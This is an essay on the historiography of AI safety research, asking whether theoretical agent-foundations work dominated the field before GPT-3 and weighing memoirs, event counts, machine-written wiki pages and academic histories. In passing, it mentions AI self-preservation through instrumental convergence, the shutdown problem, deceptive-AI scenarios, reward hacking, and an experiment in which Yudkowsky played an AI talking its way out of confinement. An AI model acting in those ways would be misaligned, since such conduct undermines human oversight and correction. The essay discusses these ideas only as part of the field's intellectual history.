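Wei Dai, whose work on decision theory Ngo had praised, objected that this history was too kind to MIRI. Dai wrote that around 2013 MIRI had planned to build a self-improving Friendly AI with a small team that might include just one philosopher. Dai argued that more money from Open Philanthropy in 2016 would have funded that attempt.

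Ngo asked for evidence that MIRI still had this plan in 2016. Dai replied that he knew of no clear retraction until much later, and that a former MIRI researcher had told him some time after 2016 that the institute was trying to recruit people for a serious push toward general AI. Another reader doubted this because Yudkowsky has said in an interview that he did his crying in 2015, which the reader took to mean that he had by then lost hope of solving alignment in time.

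Ngo's main answer was that MIRI's plan would fail gracefully. Its first step was to understand agents rather than to spend a lot of money and computing power on systems nobody understood. If MIRI had completed that step, it would also have understood its situation much better before deciding what to do next.

He seems to have accepted part of the objection. In the second post of *What just happened?*, he cited Dai's comment and wrote that, as he understood it, MIRI had been trying to build general AI itself on the basis of agent foundations. In 2018 MIRI announced that it was searching for a replacement for gradient descent, which gives this some support.

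The dispute weakens Ngo's contrast between early researchers who wanted to understand intelligence and later ones who wanted to build it, since some people at MIRI apparently wanted to do both. It is not evidence of how much of the field's work was agent foundations.

### When the change came

Ngo dates the start of the shift toward practical, empirical work to about when OpenAI opened and Open Philanthropy became active in the field. That was around 2015, about five years before GPT-3. His chronology is therefore inconsistent with the claim that theory prevailed until large language models arrived.

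Krueger dates the main change later. He uses "pragmatic" for research that looks for solutions within current approaches to AI instead of more fundamental ones. He says this work gained ground slowly for a few years, then surged from 2020, when large language models made its value obvious.

His *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* explains why GPT-3 made such a difference. The model had learned only to predict the next word of text from the internet, so it did not reliably follow instructions. But if users typed a short list of fruits with their French names, and then the word "apple", they could expect it to continue with "pomme". GPT-3 could already translate, but it was hard to get it to do so when asked. Most AI researchers had ignored or dismissed the alignment problem, and now they needed to solve a version of it to make a product people could use.

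Krueger had faced that dismissal for years. When he went to Montreal in 2013 to study deep learning under Yoshua Bengio, he was already worried that AI could cause human extinction. He later told Canada's parliament that he had hoped the experts would have good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about it.

Krueger's memoir, *Diary of a Doomer*, describes an argument on his research group's mailing list about the Future of Life Institute's first open letter. Bengio had shared an article criticising the letter, and Krueger defended the letter. Of the 66 replies, 21 were from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger quoted a passage on corrigible systems from the institute's research priorities, then the last sentence of a cited paper's abstract, which called the problem of a workable shutdown button "wide-open". The paper was MIRI's *Corrigibility*, but Krueger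 mentioned neither its title nor MIRI, so one of MIRI's ideas reached a leading deep-learning group uncredited, through another organisation's document.

MIRI is also missing from the memoir's account of the following years. In the instalment of *Diary of a Doomer* that runs to 2016, Bostrom, Stuart Russell, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk bring the risk to researchers' attention. Krueger credits *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and the first workshop on AI safety at a top machine-learning conference with giving the subject some legitimacy. Even Russell had limited influence in Krueger's circle, where people dismissed him as a representative of old-fashioned AI. The memoir supports the suspicion that agent foundations was much less visible to machine-learning researchers than to readers of LessWrong, though it is one person's memory of one laboratory and the conferences he attended.

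Ngo's and Krueger's dates are compatible because they mark different changes. Around 2015, a few people and funders inside the narrow field began to favour empirical work, and by 2017 they were spending more on it than on theory. From 2020, many machine-learning researchers who had never belonged to that field became interested.

This may be one source of the claim that agent foundations dominated. The later change was far larger and easier to notice, so someone who joined the field during the surge could easily assume that practical work began then and that earlier work was theory.

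### Who belonged to the field

In *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, Krueger also suggests how the field came to be defined so broadly. He recalls that people worried about extinction adopted the term "AI safety" around 2015. He thinks they were trying to make their subject respectable by broadening it to include problems such as keeping self-driving cars from crashing. This worked well enough that some self-described AI safety researchers had little to do with existential risk. Others then promoted the phrase "AI existential safety" to restore the narrower meaning.

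If Krueger is right, agent foundations has a low share in counts such as Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's partly because an attempt to recruit allies succeeded. This is another reason not to use the wide counts against claims about the original group.

The meaning of "alignment" changed too. Krueger says people introduced the term for the specific problem of making an AI's goals match its makers' goals well enough that they could safely trust it. After GPT-3, it often meant little more than getting language models to do what their users want. In his 2021 doctoral thesis, he wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the most common name for technical work on existential risk, but that "alignment" had since overtaken it. A search of the early record for "alignment" could therefore miss practical work that went by another name.

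A reader of Ngo's first post similarly found the phrase "the alignment community" confusing, thought it probably glossed over too much, and wondered whether holding a community responsible for anything was helpful. Ngo had written that this community planned to advance alignment faster than AI's general capabilities, but had mostly done the opposite. In his second post, he conceded that he should be more precise about who was pursuing the plan, because it did not seem to have guided MIRI much. He thought the plan became important only later, as people influenced by effective altruism joined the field.

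The question matters because a field can change direction without anyone in it changing their mind. If 7 of a field's 10 researchers do theory and 25 experimenters then join, theory's share falls from 70 percent to 20 percent even if every theorist continues. Much of the change between 2014 and 2017 happened this way, because MIRI kept growing but other organisations grew much faster.

Some people turned away from theory. Christiano developed a different approach, and MIRI itself prioritized engineering from 2017. But most of the researchers who filled the new safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI had never worked on agent foundations. Theorists became a minority in these years more because others joined the field than because theorists changed direction.

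### Whether giving up theory was a mistake

Several readers disputed the lesson Ngo drew, but not his history. One doubted that a theory of intelligence could be as simple and powerful as those in physics, and suspected that any such theory would need wildly unrealistic assumptions. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton or about life before Darwin. He wrote that it is hard to tell in advance whether a subject is messy or only looks messy because nobody understands it yet.

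Another reader argued that engineering often has to come before science, since steam engines were in commercial use for more than a century before thermodynamics existed. Someone else pointed out that James Watt's engine relied on research into heat by his friend Joseph Black, but agreed that the science had also depended on the machines. The example suggests that experiments on language models could help theorists as well as compete with them for money and staff.

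A third objection was that advancing AI's capabilities may have been much easier than advancing alignment. In that case, the field could have ended up where it did without anyone making an obvious mistake, because there may have been no better option. Ngo's history can't settle this, since it describes only the choices people made.

The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team, which works on supervising AI that is hard for people to check, had a different complaint, that Ngo's views seemed to recommend restricting which questions researchers may ask. This person thought real scientific progress requires the opposite.

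The main disagreement is over how to interpret the success of deep learning. One reader wrote that the outlook of Christiano and Dario Amodei had held up better than anyone else's predictions from that time. Ngo agrees that Christiano's prediction has been right so far, because developers have come much closer to general AI without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. But he thinks Christiano's framework left out the possibility that developers might build an AI without understanding intelligence and still need that understanding to align it.

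Ngo now favours this kind of agent foundations, with theory that applies to neural networks. The early theorists, as the LessWrong commenter described them, hoped instead for a new kind of AI. Because the aims differ, the failure of the earlier one doesn't show that Ngo's will fail, but the early achievements he admires are also weaker evidence that it will succeed.

### Does either lesson need a majority?

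Aschenbrenner's conclusion that far more machine-learning researchers should work on alignment hardly depends on how many people were doing theory. If half of the 300 alignment researchers in his estimate had been theorists, and those theorists had all switched to experiments, the number of experimenters would have doubled to 300. That is still only 0.3 percent of the number of people he thought were working on machine learning.

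A harsher version of his lesson is that the field wasted most of its effort on theory before GPT-3. That can be true only if theory took most of the effort, and from 2017 it did not even have the most money. Another version is that theory's prominence put off machine-learning researchers who might have helped. This could be true even if theory was a small share of the work, provided it was what outsiders noticed. Krueger's memoir gives this version limited support. The researchers he argued with mostly thought that advanced AI was too far away or that talk of extinction was science fiction, and decision theory doesn't come up in the conversations he describes.

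Ngo criticises Open Philanthropy, arguing that MIRI deserved more money because it had recognised the danger early. His argument also doesn't depend on agent foundations having been most of the field's work, since an institute of any size could have recognised the danger early. A small MIRI even fits his complaint that funders kept it small. One reader who defended the search for a theory of intelligence wrote that only MIRI and a few academics had come close to trying it. This view is incompatible with the claim that most of the field was doing agent foundations, except in the earliest years, when a few people were most of the field.

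Only the claim that the whole field changed course requires theory to have led the field at some point. One can reasonably say that theory led technical research in 2013 and 2014, but those two years are a small part of the period before GPT-3.

### What each author was in a position to see

Aschenbrenner and Ngo disagree sharply about the value of theory, but they agree that it was prominent. A large role for theory suits both of their arguments, because it gives Aschenbrenner more misdirected effort to complain about and makes the loss of the science Ngo describes more serious. Both also wrote for online forums where theory was easy to find. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if one of them had a reason to play theory down.

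Aschenbrenner wanted to persuade machine-learning researchers that alignment needed their skills, so he had reason to stress how little of the existing work used them. Krueger, by contrast, built his career in university machine learning, and he naturally remembers the arguments he had there better than research he mostly encountered from outside. When he calls himself, as far as he knows, the second person to enter AI largely out of concern about extinction, he must be using "AI" in a sense that excludes most of MIRI's circle. He has also become an advocate. The biographical note to Krueger (2026), *Mitigating the Risk of Extinction Ought to Be an Overriding Priority*, describes him as the founding head of Evitable, a nonprofit that aims to help society confront the risks of AI.

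Ngo saw two of the main company laboratories from the inside, which makes him a valuable witness to events there from 2018 onward. He has less first-hand knowledge of MIRI's early years, which ended before he arrived. He did not check the sequence with most of the people in it, but he asked for corrections and made some. For instance, he withdrew a criticism of Amodei over the release of a paper after seeing further evidence. He also noted that a recent book by Sebastian Mallaby implies Christiano supported scaling up GPT-2, but that Christiano told him he did not.

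A researcher from a Prague group that studies the alignment of complex systems pointed out that people paid attention to Ngo partly because he had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI. In early 2023 the Prague group had discussed several ideas for making language models more capable, including giving them space to work through a problem in writing. It chose not to publish them and continued its theoretical work, then struggled to keep staff and raise money. The researcher argued that people get almost no credit for steps they decide not to take. Ngo agreed that his background should make readers more sceptical of him and of the strategies he recommended.

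## A 2026 event count and machine-written histories

Aschenbrenner, Ngo and Krueger wrote about the field largely from memory. In July 2026, a LessWrong user tried to rely on data instead and published a genealogy of AI safety based on a table of 323 events from 2005 to June 2026, including new organisations, publications, grants and changes of strategy. The user wanted to check the familiar story, which they distrusted, that a few philosophers worried about superintelligence until language models arrived.

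One of the main results nevertheless seems to offer weak support for the dominance claim, at least in the formative period. Events in the category "foundations and strategy" made up 67 percent of the total from 2005 to 2013, but only 6 percent from 2024 to mid-2026. However, the 67 percent consists of six events, and probably only two of them concern agent foundations.

The table covers roughly the narrow field. Its event counts measure what the compiler found and thought worth recording, which is closest to attention, not staff, money or research output.

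### Six events out of nine

The table has nine events for 2005 to 2013. The compiler's account of those years identifies eight of them:

| Year given | Event | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Founding of FHI | Macrostrategy |
| 2005 | Founding of MIRI | Agent foundations |
| 2010 | Founding of DeepMind | AI capabilities |
| 2011 | Founding of GCRI | Macrostrategy |
| 2012 | Founding of the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills | Community |
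| 2013 | Founding of CSER | Macrostrategy |
| 2013 | Founding of the Foundational Research Institute, which studied AI risk among other subjects | Macrostrategy |
| 2013 | MIRI's change from outreach to mathematics | Agent foundations |

The "Foundations and strategy" category combines agent foundations, value learning, forecasting and macrostrategy, which is broad reasoning about humanity's long-term risks. The four macrostrategy events and the two on agent foundations make six out of nine, or 67 percent, so the unidentified event probably belongs to another category. Agent foundations would then have 22 percent of the events. Its share could be as high as a third if the unidentified event was also on agent foundations and the compiler classified one of the other six differently.

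The two agent foundations events are MIRI's founding and its change of strategy in April 2013, and neither is a piece of research. The compiler dates the founding to 2005 because MIRI supposedly turned to the risks of AI then. But MIRI dates its founding to 2000 and its turn to alignment to around 2003, both before the table begins. Without the founding, agent foundations would have one event out of eight. The change of strategy did mark the start of a sustained research programme, but only in the last of the table's nine years.

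The count includes only nine events, so reclassifying one can change the result by 11 percentage points. For example, *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, which lists safety organisations and their staff, classifies FHI as miscellaneous technical research. Following that classification would lower the 67 percent to 56. The compiler's choice is better, since FHI worked mainly on strategy.

Macrostrategy was also the largest category from 2013 to 2016, with 10 of 27 events. MIRI prioritized agent foundations in those four years, so even in this table, agent foundations does not rank first for the period when it was most active.

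### How 67 percent became 6

The table has 82 events from 2024 to mid-2026, excluding grants and other payments. If the 6 percent refers to these, the number of events in foundations and strategy hardly fell, from six to about five. Their share fell because the number of other events rose from three to about 77.

The number of foundations and strategy events per year tripled, because the last period is only two and a half years long. The compiler relied on retrospectives for much of the early period but went through primary sources several times for recent years. The later part of the table is therefore much more complete, so the tripling doesn't mean people were doing three times as much of this work.

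Only one of the recent events in the table is about agent foundations, and it is a shift away from research. In 2024, MIRI decided to put policy and communications ahead of research.

The compiler warns several times that the number of events shows how much went into the table, not how much happened, and recommends money and publications as better measures of activity. This warning is missing from the summary at the top of the post, which gives the two percentages as shares "of the field". Someone who read only the summary would conclude that two-thirds of AI safety was theory and strategy until 2013. The figure means that six of the nine events one person recorded were about organisations doing such work. It doesn't measure how many people worked there or what they produced.

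The compiler also searched arXiv for papers in each line of research and found almost none on agent foundations from before 2024, probably because the term is new and papers on decision theory or logical uncertainty don't need to use it. The project therefore probably overstates the place of agent foundations in its event table and understates it in its paper counts.

### How a table inherits visibility

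When an organisation opens or announces a new strategy, it usually publishes a dated page that is easy to find. Later writers mention the event in their histories, and people who compile tables from those histories find it there. A routine paper may be just as easy to date, but few histories mention it. The resulting table's proportions can therefore be badly wrong even if every entry is true and backed by a primary source, as this compiler required. In the formula for perceived share, visibility here is the chance that a piece of work gets an entry.

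Suppose, with invented numbers, that a theory institute opens, announces two changes of strategy and publishes 20 papers, one of them famous. A company's safety team publishes 60 papers, one of them also famous, but announces nothing. A table of notable events would have four entries for the institute and one for the company team, so theory would have 80 percent of the events but only 25 percent of the papers.

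MIRI had this kind of advantage. It accounts for three of the 11 strategy changes in the table (2013, 2018 and 2024) because it explained its plans in public. A company team that switched projects would rarely have published a post about it.

But the bias does not always favour theory. The table's last event on reward modelling, the method behind learning from human feedback, is from 2017, yet the compiler's arXiv search found 25 papers on the method and its relatives in 2021 and 1,777 in 2025. The table includes the idea's arrival but omits nearly all the later work. It favours the beginnings of lines of research, which made up most of the field's history in the formative period.

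*Timeline of AI safety* is a useful comparison because people compiled it by hand for a different purpose. One person wrote it in 2017, and Vipul Naik has made most of the updates since. Its 24 entries for 2005 to 2013 include the start of Google Brain, a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and an experiment in which Yudkowsky played an AI trying to talk its way out of confinement. Only one entry (4 percent), on MIRI's 2013 change of strategy, is clearly about agent foundations.

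By a rough sorting, 10 to 13 of the 24 entries fit under foundations and strategy, depending on how one classifies popular books. That broad category is therefore prominent in both lists, while agent foundations is a small part of each. But 4 percent isn't a reliable estimate of agent foundations' share of research, because the timeline's compilers try to include every organisation's launch but only relatively notable events of other kinds since 2000. They also left out a good deal of agent foundations, including the early discussions of decision theory on LessWrong and MIRI's workshops in 2013.

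A history's starting date can also affect the impression it gives. The yearly highlights that the timeline's author posted on the Alignment Forum began in 2013, and a reader asked why, since the earlier period seemed especially interesting. The highlights therefore start with the two years in which MIRI had the least competition in technical research. Even so, those for 2013 mention forecasting and effective altruism but not MIRI's new programme.

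Another project in 2026 used a language model to read the title and abstract of every paper accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences. Because it started from a complete list, a paper did not have to be famous to be counted. The model classed 2,328 papers as AI safety, and their share of accepted papers rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026. But the list leaves out forum posts and MIRI's own reports and covers only the last two years of the growth period, so it can't replace the event table for the early field.

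### An encyclopedia page written by a language model

Longterm Wiki's *The MIRI Era* is a quick, machine-written history of 2000 to 2015. It is useful here as an example of how an accepted account gets repeated, not as evidence of what happened.

Longterm Wiki's creator has language models write all of it, mostly through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The aim is to represent something like the median view of people in effective altruism who focus on the long-term future. A basic page costs about $3 to $6 to produce, and the creator can then run automatic improvements at several prices. The standard one costs $5 to $8 and includes a research step. A "polish" costs $2 to $3 and skips that step, so it can make the prose smoother without improving the information on the page.

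The version of the MIRI page from December 2025 has about 2,500 words. A data record attached to it names six sources:

- Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI* (2001)
- his Sequences
- his 2008 debate with Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might surpass people
- Bostrom's *Superintelligence*
- a 2013 paper by Bostrom on preventing existential risk
- the Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter

The text has no footnotes, so a reader can't tell which source supports which statement. Yudkowsky or Bostrom wrote or co-wrote five of the six sources listed. All six are well known, and none is a MIRI technical paper, an annual review or a budget, so the list has the same bias toward famous documents as the event table.

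The page contains several small errors that anyone who looked up the sources could have caught. It gives "Open Letter on AI Safety" as the title of a letter that was called "Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence". It also lists an essay on AI and global risk among the key essays of the Sequences, though Yudkowsky wrote it as a chapter for a 2008 book on global catastrophes.

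According to the page, MIRI's work was mostly philosophical until 2010 and became increasingly technical from then until 2015. This makes theory look like a continuous 15-year project. Three of the six sources the page names are from before 2010, so they can't show what MIRI did afterwards, and the other three are not about its research programme. The page doesn't list MIRI's own review of 2013, which would have shown how long outreach took priority.

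The page also describes the field as growing from fewer than 10 people to hundreds of researchers by 2015. That is far too many under the narrow boundary, since MIRI and the three company teams together had only about a dozen technical researchers at the end of 2016. The page doesn't specify who is counted, but "hundreds" could be right if it includes everyone with some interest in the subject, such as the 300 or so researchers who applied for the Future of Life Institute's first grants.

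One Longterm Wiki page attributes MIRI's founding to the insight that safety work had to start before AI became dangerous. But the founders at first expected an intelligent AI to be moral because of its intelligence, although the official purpose on MIRI's early tax forms did call for a "Friendly" AI. The wiki's separate page on MIRI contradicts the first, correctly giving the original mission as speeding up AI.

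That separate page dates MIRI's turn to safety to 2005 and cites Wikipedia. The LessWrong table gives the same year for MIRI's founding. Both recent histories may have taken the year, directly or indirectly, from the same encyclopedia article, so their agreement doesn't confirm it, and MIRI's own date is the better one to use.

The MIRI page does not claim that agent foundations made up most of AI safety research. Much of it is about Yudkowsky's essays, his disagreements with Hanson, and *Superintelligence*. It gives logical uncertainty, decision theory and an agent's trust in its successors a few lines each, and names no results. It also mentions Stuart Russell and academic work on robustness. But its title uses one institute's name for a 15-year period, and its table of organisations lists that institute's focus as agent foundations and decision theory. A reader who skimmed the page could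 easily conclude that agent foundations was what the field did for 15 years.

The page adds no new documents, interviews or counts to support such a conclusion, and according to the wiki's automatic summary, it offers "minimal novel analysis". Anyone who cited it alongside the histories by people in the field would count much the same account twice.

A language model working without sources does worse. GPT-5-mini wrote LLMpedia's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entirely from what it retained from training, and a notice on the article warns of possible errors. The article names Louie Helm and Brian Tomasik as Yudkowsky's co-founders instead of Brian and Sabine Atkins. According to the article, MIRI emerged in 2000 from forums linked to LessWrong, which did not exist until 2009. It also lists formal verification as one of MIRI's main subjects, although MIRI had deliberately left that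 to others.

Some of these mistakes may come from differences in visibility. People write about LessWrong and MIRI together so often, and mention the Atkinses so seldom, that a model could easily wrongly name the website as the institute's origin. One article is too little to establish a pattern, but LLMpedia gives no sources for its history, so a reader has to look elsewhere to discover that it names the wrong founders.

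## Histories by scholars, critics and journalists since 2022

Academics and critics who have written about the early history of AI safety since 2022 mostly explain where the field's ideas came from. Their claims about influence are better supported than the claim that theory made up most of the research.

The main accounts have different subjects. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden and colleagues, 2023) covers the narrow field of research on preventing existential catastrophes from AI. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measures how little safety and ethics researchers work together and sketches the background of each group. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) studies AI safety as an "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values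 and its own ways of producing knowledge. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Gebru and Torres, 2024) examines why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Account | Ideas | Institutions | Technical work | Theory's share before 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burden and colleagues | Early speculation, then Yudkowsky and Bostrom | MIRI and FHI, then many others | Mostly theory before 2014, more experiments afterwards | "Largely theoretical" before 2014, with no count |
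| Roytburg and Miller | Bostrom and Yudkowsky | Effective altruism | Starts with *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* | No claim |
| Ahmed and colleagues | Effective altruism, longtermism, existential risk | Forums, career advice, prizes, funders | One of four activities that sustain the community | Not part of the main argument |
| Gebru and Torres | Eugenics and seven later ideologies | Companies building AGI | A call to build systems for defined tasks instead | Not part of the main argument |

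### "Largely theoretical" before 2014

Burden and colleagues divide the history into three eras. Until about 2000, writers such as the mathematician I. J. Good speculated about machines that could design better machines. In the second era, which ended with Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014, researchers reasoned more rigorously about AI systems as rational agents. In the third, the success of deep learning led to more and more experiments. Burden and colleagues describe the work before 2014 as "largely theoretical".

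That phrase is a claim about the amount of work in the narrow field during the formative period, and it is very probably true. But most of the theory they describe from those years falls outside agent foundations, and much of it is philosophical argument about why advanced AI could be dangerous. In Bostrom's best-known example, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. Asking for just a million paperclips might not help, because the machine could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly and might use the whole planet to keep checking.

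Burden and colleagues also describe Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", that an AI of any intelligence could have any goal, and "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals would want many of the same things, such as resources and their own survival. These arguments use the same idealised agent as MIRI's mathematics, but can be understood without a theory of logical uncertainty. In their account of this era, Burden and colleagues mention decision theory only as a tool for thinking about rational agents. The only part of MIRI's technical programme they describe is the shutdown problem from *Corrigibility*.

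They also say they will mainly discuss two prominent researchers from the second era, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. This is a sensible way to write a short history of ideas, but it leaves out academics working on machine ethics or on when a machine should defer to a person. The chapter therefore can't show what most researchers interested in safe AI were doing.

Burden and colleagues summarise four prominent research directions from the years after 2014: MIRI's work on embedded agency, interpretability, Christiano's iterated amplification, and debate, in which two language models argue about the answer to a question and a person judges between them. The last two are ways for people to supervise AI systems that outperform them at a task. Burden and colleagues thought iterated amplification had received more work than any other alignment proposal.

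Listing MIRI's approach as one direction in four shows that the authors saw it as a minority approach by then, but not that it had a quarter of the researchers. They also warn that their list is not exhaustive. They introduce MIRI's approach by remarking that not every approach had "switched" to experiments on neural networks. "Switched" suggests that theorists changed their minds, but Burden and colleagues also report that deep learning brought in new people and money.

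Some of the theoretical work after 2014 had little to do with MIRI's programme. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI risk, questioned the argument from instrumental convergence. Even if most possible AI designs would seek power, he argued, developers don't pick a design at random. Most combinations of open and closed windows on an aeroplane include at least one open window, but engineers make sure that planes fly with all of them closed. A count with only "theory" and "experiments" as categories would put this argument with MIRI's theorems.

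The chapter also gives examples of experimental work from before GPT-3. *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Safety Gym and SafeLife, released between 2017 and 2019, are sets of simple simulated environments that test whether an agent behaves safely. Standard algorithms did badly on the first two. SafeLife tests for unwanted side effects in a world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules.

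Burden and colleagues thus date the turn toward experiments to about six years before GPT-3. Their history supports the claim that theory came first, but counts against the claim that theory dominated until large language models arrived. They welcome the change and present the whole history as progress from speculation to a rigorous discipline, which could have led them to make the early years look more speculative than they were.

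### From two thinkers to five problems

Roytburg and Miller's three-paragraph background section on AI safety begins with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, then moves to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which they credit with turning philosophical concerns into a technical agenda. It omits MIRI's 2014 agenda and the research that followed from it. Someone who relied on this history might think that the field before 2016 consisted of philosophers and had no technical research for agent foundations to dominate.

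Roytburg and Miller link some of the five concrete problems to earlier ideas. They connect harmful side effects to Bostrom's paperclips, which is reasonable given the debate about superintelligence that Amodei and colleagues were responding to. They also connect reward hacking to Yudkowsky's scenarios of deceptive AI, but the evidence for that link is weaker because Amodei and colleagues cited none of MIRI's papers when they discussed reward hacking.

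The section also attributes to Yudkowsky the view that any superintelligence built with current methods would escape control and cause human extinction. This poorly describes his early work, in which, Burden and colleagues write, he seemed to believe people could control a superintelligence if they made it "Friendly". A short history can easily present a famous person's latest opinion as if it dated from the field's beginnings.

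Roytburg and Miller can't test their account of the origins with their own data, because it starts in 2020. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences, used keywords and a language model to find 6,442 on safety or ethics, and left out preprints. In the resulting network, 83 percent of the links between co-authors joined people from the same camp. If ethics researchers seldom work with safety researchers, many of them may know the history of AI safety only from summaries like Roytburg and Miller's, and many safety researchers probably know the history of AI ethics only from similar summaries.

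Other recent papers start the history at different points. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, credits Bostrom's work of 2011 and 2014 with first describing alignment as an agenda for preventing harm, separate from efforts to make AI more capable. Yudkowsky had already published his proposal in 2004 about which values to give a powerful AI, so Navaie's starting point is too late. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace safety and ethics back to older research on technology and on industrial accidents. They call Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing on existential risk the "intellectual roots" of the early focus on alignment.

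These papers reasonably support the modest claim that Bostrom and Yudkowsky helped set the questions that safety researchers later worked on. But the support is weaker than the number of papers suggests, because background sections usually rely on earlier publications, and several papers may be repeating one account.

### A community and its funders

Ahmed and colleagues describe a community that has grown since the early 2000s around effective altruism, the study of existential risk, and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. It sustains itself through online forums, career advice, forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions.

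In Overthink's interview *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said her team began by looking at the FTX Future Fund, a grant-making body that committed large sums in 2022 and was backed by Sam Bankman-Fried, then a cryptocurrency billionaire. She recalled that the community wasn't very big when the research began that year, but was very well funded. Many members had studied computer science, engineering, statistics or mathematics, and some had studied philosophy or physics. They tended to have read the same books, such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*.

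Starting from one funder's grants is a good way to study how money and ideas hold a community together, but it does not produce a representative sample of safety researchers, even for 2022. Nor can it show how many people were doing theory in 2016, when this funder did not exist.

The study also illustrates how ideas can influence people's careers without being the subject of their work. Ahmed and colleagues open with an imagined computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and takes a job building large language models. In the evenings, the student reads papers posted on the community's forums about how to make such models safer. If a field consisted of 100 people like this, a historian could trace all their careers to Bostrom's book, while someone counting researchers by subject would record 100 machine-learning researchers and no philosophers.

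### Gebru and Torres on the race to build AGI

TESCREAL is an acronym for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies form a single movement with roots in twentieth-century eugenics, and that this movement gave rise to the effort to build AGI. In their view, AGI developers also use the language of safety to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for well-defined tasks instead, because researchers can develop safety protocols for those.

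In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls the TESCREAL ideologies "a central reason" that OpenAI and Google DeepMind are trying to build AGI at all. This bold claim about motives could be true even if theorists didn't do most of the safety research, because the movement could have inspired people to found companies, whatever those companies' safety teams then worked on.

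Torres's later reference entry, *TESCREAL*, dates the movement to the early 1990s and describes it as enormously influential in Silicon Valley since about 2015. Other safety groups began to grow much faster than MIRI at roughly the same time. If Torres is right, the ideology became more powerful while agent foundations' share of the field was falling.

In Asterisk's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan questioned the argument. Torres had criticised Yudkowsky for arguing that it would be better to torture one person than to let an unimaginably large number of people get dust specks in their eyes. Brennan replied that analytic philosophers of all kinds use repugnant thought experiments, so Torres might really be objecting to analytic ethics. The reply doesn't address who funded or founded the AI companies. But it does raise a common difficulty in tracing ideas, since a feature that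 a movement shares with many outsiders is poor evidence of the movement's influence.

### What counting papers can miss

Critics of the AI safety movement could accept every count of papers and staff and still argue that a small network shaped the field. Funders choose which risks to fund, their grants pay for jobs, and researchers move toward topics that will get them hired. Someone who studies neural networks purely out of curiosity might therefore hold a job that exists only because a donor was worried about human extinction.

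Paper counts also omit work that was never written. *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024) quotes a similar argument from Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf, who introduced a special issue of the journal First Monday on AI and power. They think the wealth, power and ideology of a few industrialists appear to limit what computer scientists can say in mainstream publications. If so, the number of papers on a topic partly reflects what those industrialists wanted.

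This is a good reason not to treat paper counts as a measure of influence. But the influence did not necessarily belong to agent foundations. Open Philanthropy, which was part of the same network, doubted the value of MIRI's research and gave much of its money to other groups. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a book chapter about donors, describes their efforts as unusually focused on technical issues rather than social ones. Its examples of technical issues are explaining what AI models do and aligning them with human values. Funders may well have shaped the field partly by drawing it away from decision theory and logic.

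The main reply to the critics is that a history of ideas can leave out most of the people who did the work. If two thinkers raise a problem and 98 researchers spend ten years on it, the two are only 2 percent of the field, even if they deserve all the credit for the question. The 98 may also have learned of the problem elsewhere. Many of the researchers in Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review of peer-reviewed papers worked on problems such as noisy data, which engineers would have had to solve even if Bostrom had never written about AI.

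Critics can answer that they are describing a movement to which such researchers did not belong. Ahmed made a similar distinction in the interview, pointing out that people had studied biased hiring software and mistaken arrests based on face recognition for many years before any community called itself "AI safety". Whether that research counts as safety depends on the definition. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) examine the simple view that any research aiming to prevent or reduce harm from AI is safety research. They find that this view conflicts with how many safety researchers and organisations talk about their field.

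On that simple view, agent foundations would have an even smaller share than in the wide counts, because research on discrimination would also count. Critics have good reason to leave that research out of a history of one movement, but they can't use such a history to show what most research on the harms of AI was about.

### Journalists on laboratories and insularity

Journalists who write about AI companies cover another part of the field. Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025) is about OpenAI, and Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* (2026) is about DeepMind and its co-founder Demis Hassabis. Such books are likely to mention safety researchers when they join a company, argue with its leaders or leave. Mallaby's disputed suggestion that Christiano supported scaling up GPT-2, for example, concerns a decision at OpenAI. Their readers could easily underestimate research that had no direct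 effect on a company, including most of MIRI's.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* could leave the opposite impression. Its premise is that researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem, which freed them from academia's baggage but perhaps also deprived them of some of its strengths. That description fits MIRI and the forums, but it fits CHAI much less well and doesn't fit the DeepMind and OpenAI researchers who published in the usual machine-learning style.

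### How "gaining influence" became "dominate"

A claim about influence can become stronger as later writers cite it. Ahmed and colleagues wrote that the AI safety community's claims were "gaining influence" in debates about the harms of AI. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites Ahmed and colleagues in a sentence about an epistemic culture that "drives much of today's research and policymaking". Silva and Oduro's *Whose Safety?* (2026) cites a 2023 version of the study in a sentence about an epistemic culture that has "grown to dominate" AI governance and evaluation.

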